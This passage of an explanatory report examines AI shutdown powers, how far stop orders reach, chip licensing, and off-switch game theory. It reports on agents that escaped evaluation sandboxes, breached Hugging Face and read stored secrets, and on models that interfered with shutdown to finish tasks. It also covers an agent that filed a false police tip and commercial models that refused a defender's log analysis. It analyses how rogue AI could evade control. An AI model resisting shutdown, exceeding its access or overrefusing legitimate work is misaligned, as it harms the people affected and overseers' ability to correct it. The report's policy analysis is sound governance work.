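| Chance that every hospital has an interruption in the same year | 2% | About 1 in 300 million |

The second country has more interruptions, and its AI is harder to shut down in an emergency. It loses the same amount of service on average, since five 2% chances of losing a fifth of the service add up to the same expected loss as one 2% chance of losing all of it. But it almost never loses all its service at once, so hospitals whose provider fails can get help from hospitals whose AI still works.

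These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the providers fail independently. If the five providers rent space in the same data centre or build on the same model, one fault could stop them all. If all five are American, one directive from the Commerce Department could cut off every foreign customer, so Europeans who fear being cut off by Washington would gain little from having five to choose from. A kill-switch law can create a similar choke point. H.R. 9917, for example, would give one official authority over every large provider, however many there were.

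The tension eases if only one provider has the fault. Officials in the second country could then stop that provider while 80% of hospitals carried on, so they could reasonably act on weaker evidence. The tension is worst when the same dangerous model runs at all five providers, or when an agent can move between them. A sensible compromise would be many providers, each with its own switch, and much stricter conditions on any order that stops them all.

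### Limits on a shutdown power

Much of the fear of abuse is a fear of unchecked power, and lawmakers can set limits on that power. The table compares three proposals. It leaves out Kennedy's bill, which would have the companies activate the switch.

| Limit | H.R. 9917 | Sobel's amendment | UK government's vendor directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined trigger | Yes, but broad | Yes, with a catastrophic risk | Broad: a possible risk to national security |
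| Approval by several parties | No, only consultation | No | Not for each order, but Parliament approves who can receive one |
| Notice and reasons | Report to Congress | Report to Parliament within seven days | Yes, with exceptions for national security |
| Court review | Federal appeals court | High Court, if ministers use enforcement powers | Judicial review |
| Expiry date | No | No | No end date required |
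| Assurances to allies | No | No | No |

Sobel's trigger applies only to severe problems, but it covers deliberate misuse by people, and the AI system need only have contributed to the problem. If a gang used a chatbot to help write the software for an attack on the power grid, a minister might have grounds to stop the chatbot for everyone. The amendment also doesn't explicitly require orders to be proportionate, as the other two proposals do, even though an order could close an entire data centre. Sobel's severity threshold combined with a proportionality test would be a better trigger than any of the three.

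None of the proposals requires a second person to approve an order. A second approver who is on call need not take long, though the proposals' sponsors may fear delay. A duty judge would be a stronger check than another minister, who answers to the same head of government.

Sobel's amendment has the strictest openness requirements. The minister would have to give Parliament reasons within seven days and take reasonable steps to arrange a debate in both Houses. Under the vendor directions, a minister could withhold the reasons and forbid the recipient to reveal that the order existed. Secrecy is reasonable if publicity would help an attacker, but it would also help a minister who was abusing the power. Sending a confidential copy of the order to a judge or a parliamentary committee would reduce that risk.

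Court review usually comes after the damage, so the remedies a court can offer matter. Sobel's amendment would let the High Court award compensation, which would give ministers a reason to be careful. But this applies only when they use enforcement powers, such as closing premises, and does not expressly cover the original order. Clement-Jones, who wanted a shutdown power, also wanted stronger appeals, and proposed letting a tribunal reconsider the merits of penalties under the British bill.

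The lack of an expiry date looks like the easiest gap to fill, and the British bill contains a partial model. Ministers could use urgent regulations to expand the list of organisations that can receive directions, but the regulations would lapse after 28 days, not counting longer parliamentary breaks, unless both Houses approved them. The lapse would not undo anything already done under them. A shutdown order could similarly end after 72 hours unless a judge extended it. India's experience suggests that whoever issued the order should not decide whether to extend it.

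A dangerous system could also restart if the order lapsed. Sobel's amendment addresses this by requiring an incident report and measures to prevent a recurrence before a data centre can resume work. It also requires regular emergency exercises, which H.R. 9917 does not. But the amendment sets no deadline for the review, so a slow or hostile review could prolong the shutdown. A judge who had to approve each extension could check whether the review was making progress.

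Assurances to allies are harder to write. Reiners wants the United States to guarantee Europeans access to its AI, but an unconditional guarantee would be unwise, because the government may have to shut down a dangerous model everywhere. A more workable promise would be that the United States will cut off customers in allied countries only if it also cuts off its own. The June order, by contrast, applied only to foreign nationals. Officials who had to cut off American hospitals along with European ones would have a strong reason to check the evidence first. Congress could put the promise in the statute to make it harder for a later administration to abandon.

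## Whether a stop order can reach every copy of a system

Limits on a shutdown order matter only if the order works. An AI model is a file of parameters, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run a copy. A shutdown order goes to people, so it stops every copy only if they control every machine running one.

Suppose the model behind the hospital's payments agent proves dangerous, and officials want it stopped everywhere. If the model runs only on its developer's servers, they could probably stop it within minutes. If thousands of people have downloaded it, officials could stop some copies but not all. If it is running on machines that nobody has identified, officials would not know whom to order to shut it down.

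### A model on its developer's servers

A developer that keeps its weights private still runs them on many machines. Claude and ChatGPT run across several data centres, as Vox notes, so unplugging one building would not stop them. But the developer's software controls which requests those machines answer, and the hospital's agent needs an answer to choose its next action. Once the developer refuses its requests, the agent stalls, even if the harness is still running at the hospital.

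OpenAI has described how fast it can do this with its own research models. In a statement of 18 November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company said that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The system is called Control Room, and a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the steps:

1. A monitoring system identifies a job that should stop and sends its identifier to Control Room.
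2. Control Room marks the job as terminated.
3. When the job next asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. The software finds the mark and refuses.

A terminated job can continue for up to 35 seconds because the software saves time by briefly storing each permission instead of checking with Control Room on every request. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero.

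According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the check happens where the model runs, so it works even if a researcher forgot to include a stop function in their program. Control Room also "fails closed": if it breaks down, is switched off or is tampered with, the software refuses all requests until it is working again. An agent that disabled Control Room would therefore stop itself. But a fault in Control Room could also halt all of OpenAI's frontier research at once, which a research laboratory can tolerate more easily than a hospital could.

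In thirty-five seconds, a single agent might finish one more payment, but a large group could do much more. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents together on a famous mathematical problem about fluid flow. If each agent took an action every ten seconds, the group would take 35,000 actions before it stopped, about twice as many as in the whole Hugging Face breach. Nearly all of those actions would be harmless on a mathematical problem, but that would not be true if the agents had access to bank accounts.

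The 35-second figure applies only to research. OpenAI serves its customers through a separate, more centralised system that has its own way to take a model down, so the hospital's agent might stop faster or slower. The figure also excludes the time people need to notice the problem and decide to give the order.

Stopping the model also does not cancel what an agent has already started. Payments may still be waiting in the bank's queue. The agent may have written a program that sends a report every night, and that program will keep running without the model. Whoever stops the agent needs a list of these pending actions and running programs, which is another use for the records that a separate enforcement point keeps.

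Even with these gaps, a hosted model is the easiest kind to stop, and H.R. 9917 sensibly starts there. But the developer keeps control only while it holds every copy. Someone who stole the weights could run the model elsewhere, and commands to the developer's servers would not affect that copy.

### A model that anyone can download

Moonshot AI deliberately gave up this control when it put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face in early November 2026. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) describes the model as available for independent deployment. The model's download page includes the few commands needed to start one's own server.

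A government that wanted to stop the model a week later could have asked Moonshot to close its own hosted service, which would have worked as well as it does for OpenAI. Hugging Face could have removed the files, which would have ended new downloads from that site but not from anyone who had posted a copy elsewhere. Cloud companies that offered the model could have withdrawn it, at least in countries where the government's orders have legal force. H.R. 9917 would impose duties only on cloud companies that meet its thresholds, so a small host would have none.

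Even after these steps, every privately held copy would still work. Its owner might live abroad, ignore the order or never hear of it. Moonshot could not force a repair on these users either, because they would have to choose to install the corrected version. A developer that plans to publish weights therefore has to do its safety work before release. Constantin reported that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data, which was an attempt to do this.

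The best open-weight models are somewhat easier to control because they are so large. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte per parameter, a running copy needs 2.8 terabytes of memory. In practice that requires a cluster of specialised chips, which many users will rent. An order to the largest cloud companies could therefore end much of the model's use. But it would mostly affect people who were doing nothing wrong, and it would become less effective as engineers compress the model or smaller models catch up.

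The importance of reaching every copy depends on the danger. If the model pays some invoices twice, it is enough for each hospital to switch off its own copy, which it can do without waiting for a provider. If the model helps criminals break into banks, the copies that most need stopping belong to people who will not cooperate.

### A system that nobody can locate

A thief might hide stolen weights on private machines, or an agent might copy a model onto servers it had rented or broken into. In the scenario Vox describes, a rogue AI spreads across every server it can reach before people shut it down. A government could still issue a stop order in such a case, but it would have nobody to send it to.

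In September 2026, Michael Vermeer of RAND told Hall that existing cybersecurity tools could isolate or contain a system if defenders know where it is running. So defenders first have to find it. A large model is hard to hide because it needs many chips and a lot of electricity, and somebody either pays for these or notices that they are missing. A small model could run unnoticed in far more places.

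Finding most of the copies may not be enough, since any that remain could copy themselves again. If investigators have a 95% chance of finding each copy, and these chances are independent, the chance of finding all of 20 copies is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. For 100 copies it is about 0.6%. Independence is a simplification, because a clue to one copy may lead to others, but the number of copies clearly matters a great deal, so an early stop that keeps it low helps much more than a better search later.

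*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the costly ones, it recommends containing the system and then neutralising it, using automatic circuit breakers for accidents and measures that escalate in steps for systems that work against their operators. For the impossible ones, no response during the incident will help, so the money has to go into resilience beforehand, particularly into reducing the ways an AI system could attack.

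This distinction is useful, but responders may not know which kind of incident they face. A system with five copies in one country might look the same on the first morning as one with 5,000 copies in forty countries. Responders could reasonably assume at first that control can be regained, because a prompt response would do little harm compared with letting the system spread.

### Chips that need permission to run

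Some researchers would have an authority regularly send chips permission to continue, instead of sending a signal to stop. A chip that no longer received permission would halt. Nitzberg, for example, suggests a message every minute. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) gives the main reason for this approach, which is that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to shielded, disconnected chips in unknown locations. If chips needed regular permission to run, those that messages could not reach would halt.

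In that design, manufacturers would scatter thousands of small security circuits through each chip. Each circuit controls a simple but essential part of the chip's work and has an allowance, which starts at zero when the chip powers on. The circuit adds to the allowance when it cryptographically verifies a valid licence. If the allowance falls to zero, the circuit halts the part it controls. An attacker would have to disable or trick nearly all of these circuits, because even a few that still halted their parts would spoil the whole computation.

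The licence can cover a period of time or an amount of computation. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes cryptographic keys that each unlock a set number of operations, after which the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity. A chip that needs these keys would be worth much less to a smuggler.

A shorter licence would stop a rogue system sooner but make outages more disruptive for legitimate users. With Nitzberg's one-minute message, a chip would stop almost at once, but the hospital's agent would also stop whenever the connection failed for more than a minute. With a 30-day licence, the hospital's agent could keep running through a long outage, but a rogue system could also run for up to 30 days after the authority stopped renewing the licence. A hospital could reasonably have a longer licence than a laboratory that trains frontier models,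 although an escaped system would then have more reason to target the hospital's chips.

Manufacturers would have to build the circuits into new chips and protect them against tampering. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that enforcement could also sit in firmware, a chip's basic software, but that hardware would be more robust and take longer to develop. According to the paper, a law or treaty would probably have to require manufacturers to build in either one. Governments would have to create a body to issue the licences, either a national regulator or one under a treaty. That body would need to guard its signing keys extremely well, because a thief could use them to license any chip indefinitely, and if the body lost them, legitimate chips would start to shut down.

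*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that mechanisms able to resist an adversary may be hard to design. This is a serious concern if the adversary is a government with its own laboratories and physical possession of the chips. The paper also describes the much simpler method of unplugging a data centre from its main and backup power supplies, which outsiders could check by measuring the building's power draw. Unplugging works only for known data centres, and it would be less disruptive if operators kept AI chips separate from computers that do other important work.

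Chip licences have other limits that better engineering would not remove. They would not affect the chips that people already own, which will keep working for years. Each licence would also cover a whole chip rather than a particular model, so withholding one to stop a dangerous system would stop everything else running on that chip. The authority would still need to know which chips to refuse. It could decline to renew licences for chips reported stolen by their owners, but if an escaped agent were running undetected in a respectable company's data centre, the company would keep renewing the licences in good faith. The proposal would therefore work much better against theft and smuggling than against an escaped agent on legitimate machines.

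In an extreme emergency, the authority could stop renewing all licences everywhere. This power would make the authority the largest choke point in AI and raise all the concerns about abuse that critics have about a national shutdown power. Requiring several countries to approve a worldwide halt would reduce the risk of abuse but also the chance of a quick decision.

### RAND's last resorts

Without such chips, the options for stopping a system worldwide are poor. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considered three things the United States might do quickly and alone if an AI system threatened a catastrophe and had spread around the world, or soon would. It left out local measures such as cutting the power to data centres.

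The most drastic option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. A single detonation would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then, the pulse might not destroy the machines running the AI, because a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside to about a tenth. The pulse could also wreck power grids, which people depend on more than the AI does, and other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for the start of a war. Vermeer concluded that this may not be a viable option, but that assessment seems too mild given these problems.

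A second option is to shut down the internet to keep the system from spreading and its copies from coordinating. Vermeer examined three ways to do this:

- Network operators could withdraw the routes that direct traffic. This would require control of nearly all the world's largest operators, and most of them are probably outside the United States.
- The organisations that run the internet's central address directory could switch it off. Nine of the 12 are based in the United States, which makes this more feasible, but stored copies of the directory would keep many lookups working for about a day. A capable AI system might not need the directory at all.
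- People could physically disconnect the main exchange points and undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some groups of cables might disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private networks would remain.

All three would do enormous harm to people who depend on the internet without deleting any copy of the AI system. Responders would then have to search for the copies without the internet to coordinate their work.

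The remaining option is to use other software against the rogue system. One kind would copy itself onto as many machines as possible to use up the computing power the rogue system needs. Another, which Vermeer calls hunter/killer AI, would find the rogue system and remove it. This is more precise than a pulse or an internet shutdown, and Vermeer thinks it is more likely to work. But no such tool exists yet. If its designers restrict it enough to be sure of controlling it, the rogue system might defeat it, and if they don't, it might go rogue too. The defenders would have one advantage, because they could give their tool whole data centres while the rogue system had to scavenge for computing power.

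Vermeer calls the analysis preliminary, and it covers only what one country could do at short notice. Its conclusions are still fairly convincing because each option fails for several separate reasons. The paper recommends preparing joint responses with other countries in advance and, above all, preventing a system from spreading this far. A related exercise at RAND led to similar advice. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions in which participants played senior US security officials during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and it emphasises rapid analysis, resilience and a plan made before the crisis.

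This is why Vermeer distinguished easy local stops from almost impossible global ones. Vermeer also thought that local measures could have dealt with the incidents seen so far. A kill switch can therefore be useful even though it cannot stop a system that has spread worldwide. But it has to work while the system is still in a few known places. A law that let officials wait for proof of a catastrophe before acting might let them wait too long.

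### Whether a system would accept being stopped

An agent might also try to prevent a stop. Almost any task gives it a reason to keep running, even if it has no fear of death, because it cannot finish the task once somebody switches it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple mathematical game to analyze when an agent would have a reason to leave its off switch alone.

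The agent moves first. It can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The agent's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what that is.

Suppose the hospital's agent is considering an unusual payment. The payment has a 0.6 probability of being right, which would be worth +10 to the hospital, and a 0.4 probability of being wrong, which would be worth −10. Switching off is worth 0. The finance officer who reviews the payment makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the payment is right or wrong.

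| What the agent does | Value if the payment is right | Value if it is wrong | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits for a perfect judge | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Waits for a judge who errs with probability e | 10(1 − e) | −10e | 6 − 10e |

Paying at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. An officer with perfect judgment would allow the payment if it is right and stop it if it is wrong, so waiting for the officer's decision has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The decision is valuable to the agent because it contains information the agent lacks.

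If the officer misjudges a payment with probability e, a right payment goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a wrong one with probability e. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10(1 − e) − 0.4 × 10e = 6 − 10e. This is more than 2, the value of paying at once, only if e is below 0.4. If the officer decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth only 1, and the agent would do better to pay at once.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result for a human who always decides correctly. Waiting is then never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could be good or bad. But an agent that is certain what the human wants gains nothing by waiting, and any chance of human error gives it a reason to disable the switch. The lesson for designers is to build agents that are unsure of their objectives.

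The example also shows how fragile this deference is. Let p be the probability that the payment is right and e the officer's error rate. Acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and waiting is worth 10(p − e), so waiting is better only if e is less than 1 − p. The agent therefore defers only to a human who is wrong less often than the agent would be. At p = 0.99, the officer's error rate must be below 1% for the agent to wait. A more capable agent will often be more confident and so have less reason to accept a stop.

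Higher stakes partly offset this. If a wrong payment cost 500 instead of 10, an agent that was 99% sure would still defer to an officer who was wrong up to about a third of the time. An agent that correctly weighs rare disasters therefore has more reason to accept supervision, but only if it recognises that a disaster is possible.

Sometimes an agent should not defer to a person who tries to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where a big red off switch within the child's reach would be irresponsible. Designers also cannot simply make an agent as uncertain as possible about what people want, because an agent with no idea is useless. Extra uncertainty does more harm when the agent has more actions to choose from.

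The result depends on several assumptions, and later work has questioned most of them. The original analysis of human error modeled the agent's beliefs as a bell curve and the human's mistakes with a specific formula. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic and solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes. It shows that the agent's choice depends on five statistics, so the basic logic does not rely on the bell curve.

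A more damaging objection is that, in the game, the human's decision is the only source of information about what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself. Critics call the broader difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. Once an agent has learned everything it can about people's wishes, it learns nothing from another instruction and will act on its own best estimate. People want an off switch mainly for cases in which that estimate is wrong.

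Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that programming errors can remove an AI agent's reason to obey a shutdown command. If the designers describe the range of possible human goals incorrectly, the agent may become confident in a false conclusion and lose that reason. Carey suggested that obedience should depend on one small component that engineers can verify, rather than on the agent's whole picture of human values.

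The original game also assumes that the human knows as much about the proposed action as the agent does. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and finds that an agent may then avoid shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational. Suppose the agent has seen a supplier's confirmation and the finance officer has not. The agent may expect the officer to block a correct payment and therefore make the payment without asking. Showing the officer the confirmation could help, but agents will often know more than they can explain in the time available.

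Perhaps the theorem's largest limitation is that it does not predict how today's language models will behave, because developers do not build them as agents that calculate how much a human's decision is worth to them. In experiments by Palisade Research in 2025, several leading models sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

It is therefore safer, where possible, to use a stop mechanism that does not depend on the system's compliance. For hosted models, Control Room provides one by rejecting a job's requests whether or not the model would obey a stop order, much as Carey's small component would. Such a check cannot stop an agent that has reached machines outside its developer's control. Unless somebody finds those machines, the agent will stop only if its training has led it to obey the order.

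## Whether faults are noticed and a stop is ordered in time

Even a stop mechanism that needs no cooperation from the AI system does nothing until somebody uses it. The system keeps acting until a person or a monitoring program notices that something is wrong and somebody with the authority then decides that it justifies a stop.

### How delay adds up

If a fault does harm at a steady rate r, the total harm before the stop is r(t₁ + t₂ + t₃), where t₁ is the time people take to detect the fault, t₂ the time they take to decide on a stop, and t₃ the time they take to carry it out. The hospital's payments agent loses $18,000 a day by sending two duplicate payments of $9,000 each. At that rate, a 35-second delay in carrying out a stop costs about $7 on average, while an 81-day delay in noticing the fault costs about $1.46 million.

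OpenAI's *Control Room* gives 35 seconds as the limit for halting a research model once somebody has decided to intervene. The 81 days are the time between 18 July 2026, when Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and 7 October, when Anthropic told the police about it. A 35-second halt after an 81-day delay would make up 0.0005% of the total time, or 0.0007% if the delay was two months, as the police said. The comparison only illustrates the scale, because the two numbers come from different companies and different kinds of work, and the 81 days probably include some time between discovering the tip and reporting it.

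How quickly a stop is carried out matters more when monitoring is good. If detection and decision took 30 minutes each, a 35-second halt would be about 1% of the total delay.

The rate of harm can change over time. If an escaped agent doubled its number of copies every day, a five-hour delay would leave about 16% more copies to find, and a ten-day delay would leave about a thousand times as many. A false tip, by contrast, does its harm once, and nobody can stop it after the agent has submitted the form. An early warning could still keep detectives from wasting time on it.

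### The Hugging Face breach

The best-documented case is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face. The timeline in OpenAI's later technical report shows several earlier points at which people could have stopped the agents.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Around this date, an OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
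| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
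| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises another alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the active runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two incidents and tells Hugging Face |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version of the research model |

The stop on 19 July came six days after the break-in had ended, so a faster switch would not have helped Hugging Face. Hugging Face, which noticed the intrusion first, reports in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that its own AI-assisted monitoring had flagged it and that the company had informed law enforcement. But Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the attack, and OpenAI, which could have stopped the agents, did not know that they had attacked anyone. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

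A government with the power to order a shutdown would also have been unable to use it on 16 July, because it would have known about a serious attack by an AI system but not which company to send the order to.

Guardrails also hindered the response. Hugging Face wanted AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, but the commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident.

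The alert of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, looks like the biggest missed opportunity. Responders traced it to agents that were using an internal service in ways nobody had intended, and judged that the run could continue. Stopping the run that day would probably not have prevented the breach by itself. In early July, OpenAI took the service offline, repaired the faults it had found and resumed its evaluations, and agents were back on the public internet about a day later by a different route. A stop on 27 June would have helped only if staff had used the time to understand what the agents were doing. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet see the significance of the agents' communication with each other, and the company accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

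On 19 July, the decision took more than five and a half hours. In that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's own systems. They also solved the test problem that had started the incident, three minutes before responders began to stop them.

Even then the stop was gradual. Responders blocked the evaluation on 20 July. By 23 July they had reportedly shut down all work involving that family of research models, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved and of models derived from it. Four days later it found the leftover version. The 35-second figure therefore depends on having a complete list of what is running and where, which OpenAI lacked in July. Control Room now connects every research job that runs a model, which may be a bigger improvement than its speed.

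OpenAI also thinks that the monitoring it uses for its commercial products would have flagged the breach as unsafe. That is plausible, but the claim was made in hindsight. At the time, OpenAI monitored internal use of its models and its most advanced training runs most closely, and did not monitor every run in which a model had tools. The agents in the breach were in an evaluation that OpenAI deliberately ran without its usual safeguards.

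### Incidents discovered months later

*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) explains that the Philadelphia case began when Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the form to say it might have information about a case. The same story mentions a separate incident in which a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped first.

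Anthropic told the police about the false tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, and published an account two days later. The police had marked the tip as spam, so it seems to have done little practical harm. They still called the delay unacceptable and said such cases involve "real victims, grieving families", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. A kill switch would not have helped, because the agent's mistake was a single action. A rule in the harness against submitting forms on real websites would have prevented it.

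The Australian case had a similar delay. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June, and that the government heard about it only in September, 63 to 121 days later depending on the exact dates. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A shutdown order in September could at most have prevented another breach, and for that the government would have needed to know whether the fault was still there.

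In both cases, the people affected depended on a company to tell them. H.R. 9917 would be of limited help because its 15-day reporting period begins when a company becomes aware of an incident. A company that monitors its agents poorly could go months without reporting anything and still meet the deadline.

An incomplete search can also delay discovery. Anthropic found three earlier incidents by scanning about 141,000 records of cybersecurity evaluations that it believed had involved internet access. SecurityWeek reports that this scan missed a separate batch, which the company came across in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The new batch contained a fourth incident. An outside request exposed this gap, which is a good argument for giving outsiders access to such records.

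METR's October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* raises broader doubts. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing unintended goals. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

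This is a serious criticism even though METR agreed with the conclusion. The protection that comes from limited capability disappears as models improve, and monitoring is supposed to show when it has gone. If the monitoring is weak, a long period without alarms is poor evidence that nothing is wrong. METR could make this criticism only because it had seen material that was not public.

### From an alert to a decision

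Responders on 27 June asked whether there was enough reason to stop. OpenAI has since made pausing the default for the most serious alerts. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. If a critical security boundary has probably been crossed, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

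Under that rule, responders who received the alert at 12:03 on 19 July would have paused the runs by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. The rule might have made less difference on 27 June, when staff knew the activity was real but misjudged how much it mattered. The outcome would have depended on whether they counted the activity as a breach of a critical boundary. OpenAI is now writing down which kinds of behaviour require escalation and who may decide to pause, which addresses that kind of misjudgement more directly.

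The simplest way to order a stop sooner is to decide in advance what will trigger it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person, who can review the case afterwards. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI likewise stops a research job automatically if its monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

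How likely an alert must be to be real before a stop is justified depends on the loss the stop would cause and the harm it would prevent. Let p be the probability that the alert is real, h the harm that a stop would prevent if it is, and c the loss from stopping. A stop is worthwhile if ph > c, or equivalently if p > c/h. Suppose that pausing the hospital's agent for an afternoon costs $900 in clerks' time and would prevent a duplicate payment of $9,000. The hospital should then pause it on any alert with more than a 10% chance of being real. Ending one research task loses almost nothing, so software can do it on slight evidence. Suspending a model for every customer causes a large loss, and few people would want software to do that without human approval.

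Good monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that runs from detectors that read a model's internal activity, through AI reviewers and investigators, to human responders. OpenAI estimated in August that such monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Eran Kahana and Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, both told Hall that better monitoring is the key to catching incidents early.

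### Whether developers want to stop

Michael Vermeer of RAND thinks the larger obstacle is motivation. Vermeer told Hall that even a company that could easily build a kill switch has little incentive to use it, because a shutdown disrupts the company's work and helps its rivals.

Suppose suspending a model would cost its provider $5 million (c), and a real fault would do $50 million of harm (h). From society's point of view, the provider should stop if the chance of a real fault is above c/h, or 10%. But if the provider expects to bear only $10 million of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, it will want the chance to be above 50% before it stops. If it expects to bear less than $5 million, it has no financial reason to stop, even when it is certain the fault is real.

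One reply to Vermeer is that OpenAI has stopped work on its own models several times. Right after the Hugging Face breach, it paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on its latest models intended for release. That pause lasted two weeks, but the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI admitted to "great cost and delays". From 20 September to 1 October, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model had gained limited internet access.

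These were real sacrifices that a simple version of Vermeer's argument would not have predicted. They are weaker evidence about kill switches for products, because OpenAI paused research and the Hugging Face breach did not affect its customers' service. A company that delays its next model loses time, while one that switches off its current model also loses revenue that day and may lose customers for good.

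The first pauses came after a breach that had made headlines around the world and prompted a bill in Congress. A second breach would have damaged OpenAI far more than the first, so the company could expect to bear a larger share of the harm and had a lower threshold for stopping, which fits Vermeer's reasoning quite well. On 27 June, when nobody outside the company was watching, its staff let the run continue. They may simply have misread the alert, and nothing in OpenAI's account indicates that they were thinking about competitors.

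OpenAI had also promised in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, to "halt further development" of any model that reaches a Critical level of risk until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) noted that this commitment is voluntary and reported in July that some experts thought the company might already have crossed the line. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It kept many Astra jobs paused but let others continue under stricter security, so the halt was not complete. OpenAI could answer that the evidence was only preliminary, though the company made that assessment itself.

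OpenAI partly agrees with Vermeer. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an article from ai-today.org, summarises the company's view that its pause hurt it competitively and that a developer holding back alone can fall behind. OpenAI therefore wants developers to adopt common limits. If all of them had to pause under the same conditions, each would lose less by pausing, so a shared rule would reduce c for everyone, but it would not help a company that has not noticed its own fault.

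### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Financial markets have dealt with fast automated systems for longer than AI developers have. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, flooded the stock exchanges with unintended orders. According to an October 2013 order against the firm by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US markets, a technician had copied new code to only seven of eight servers. Old code on the eighth kept sending orders because it did not register that customers' orders had already been filled. It made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while handling 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million.

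That is about $10 million a minute, so Knight would have lost around $6 million even if a halt had taken only 35 seconds to carry out. The average is only a rough guide, because Knight realised much of the loss when it sold the unwanted shares. Still, execution time would have mattered a great deal here, although it looked negligible in the Philadelphia case.

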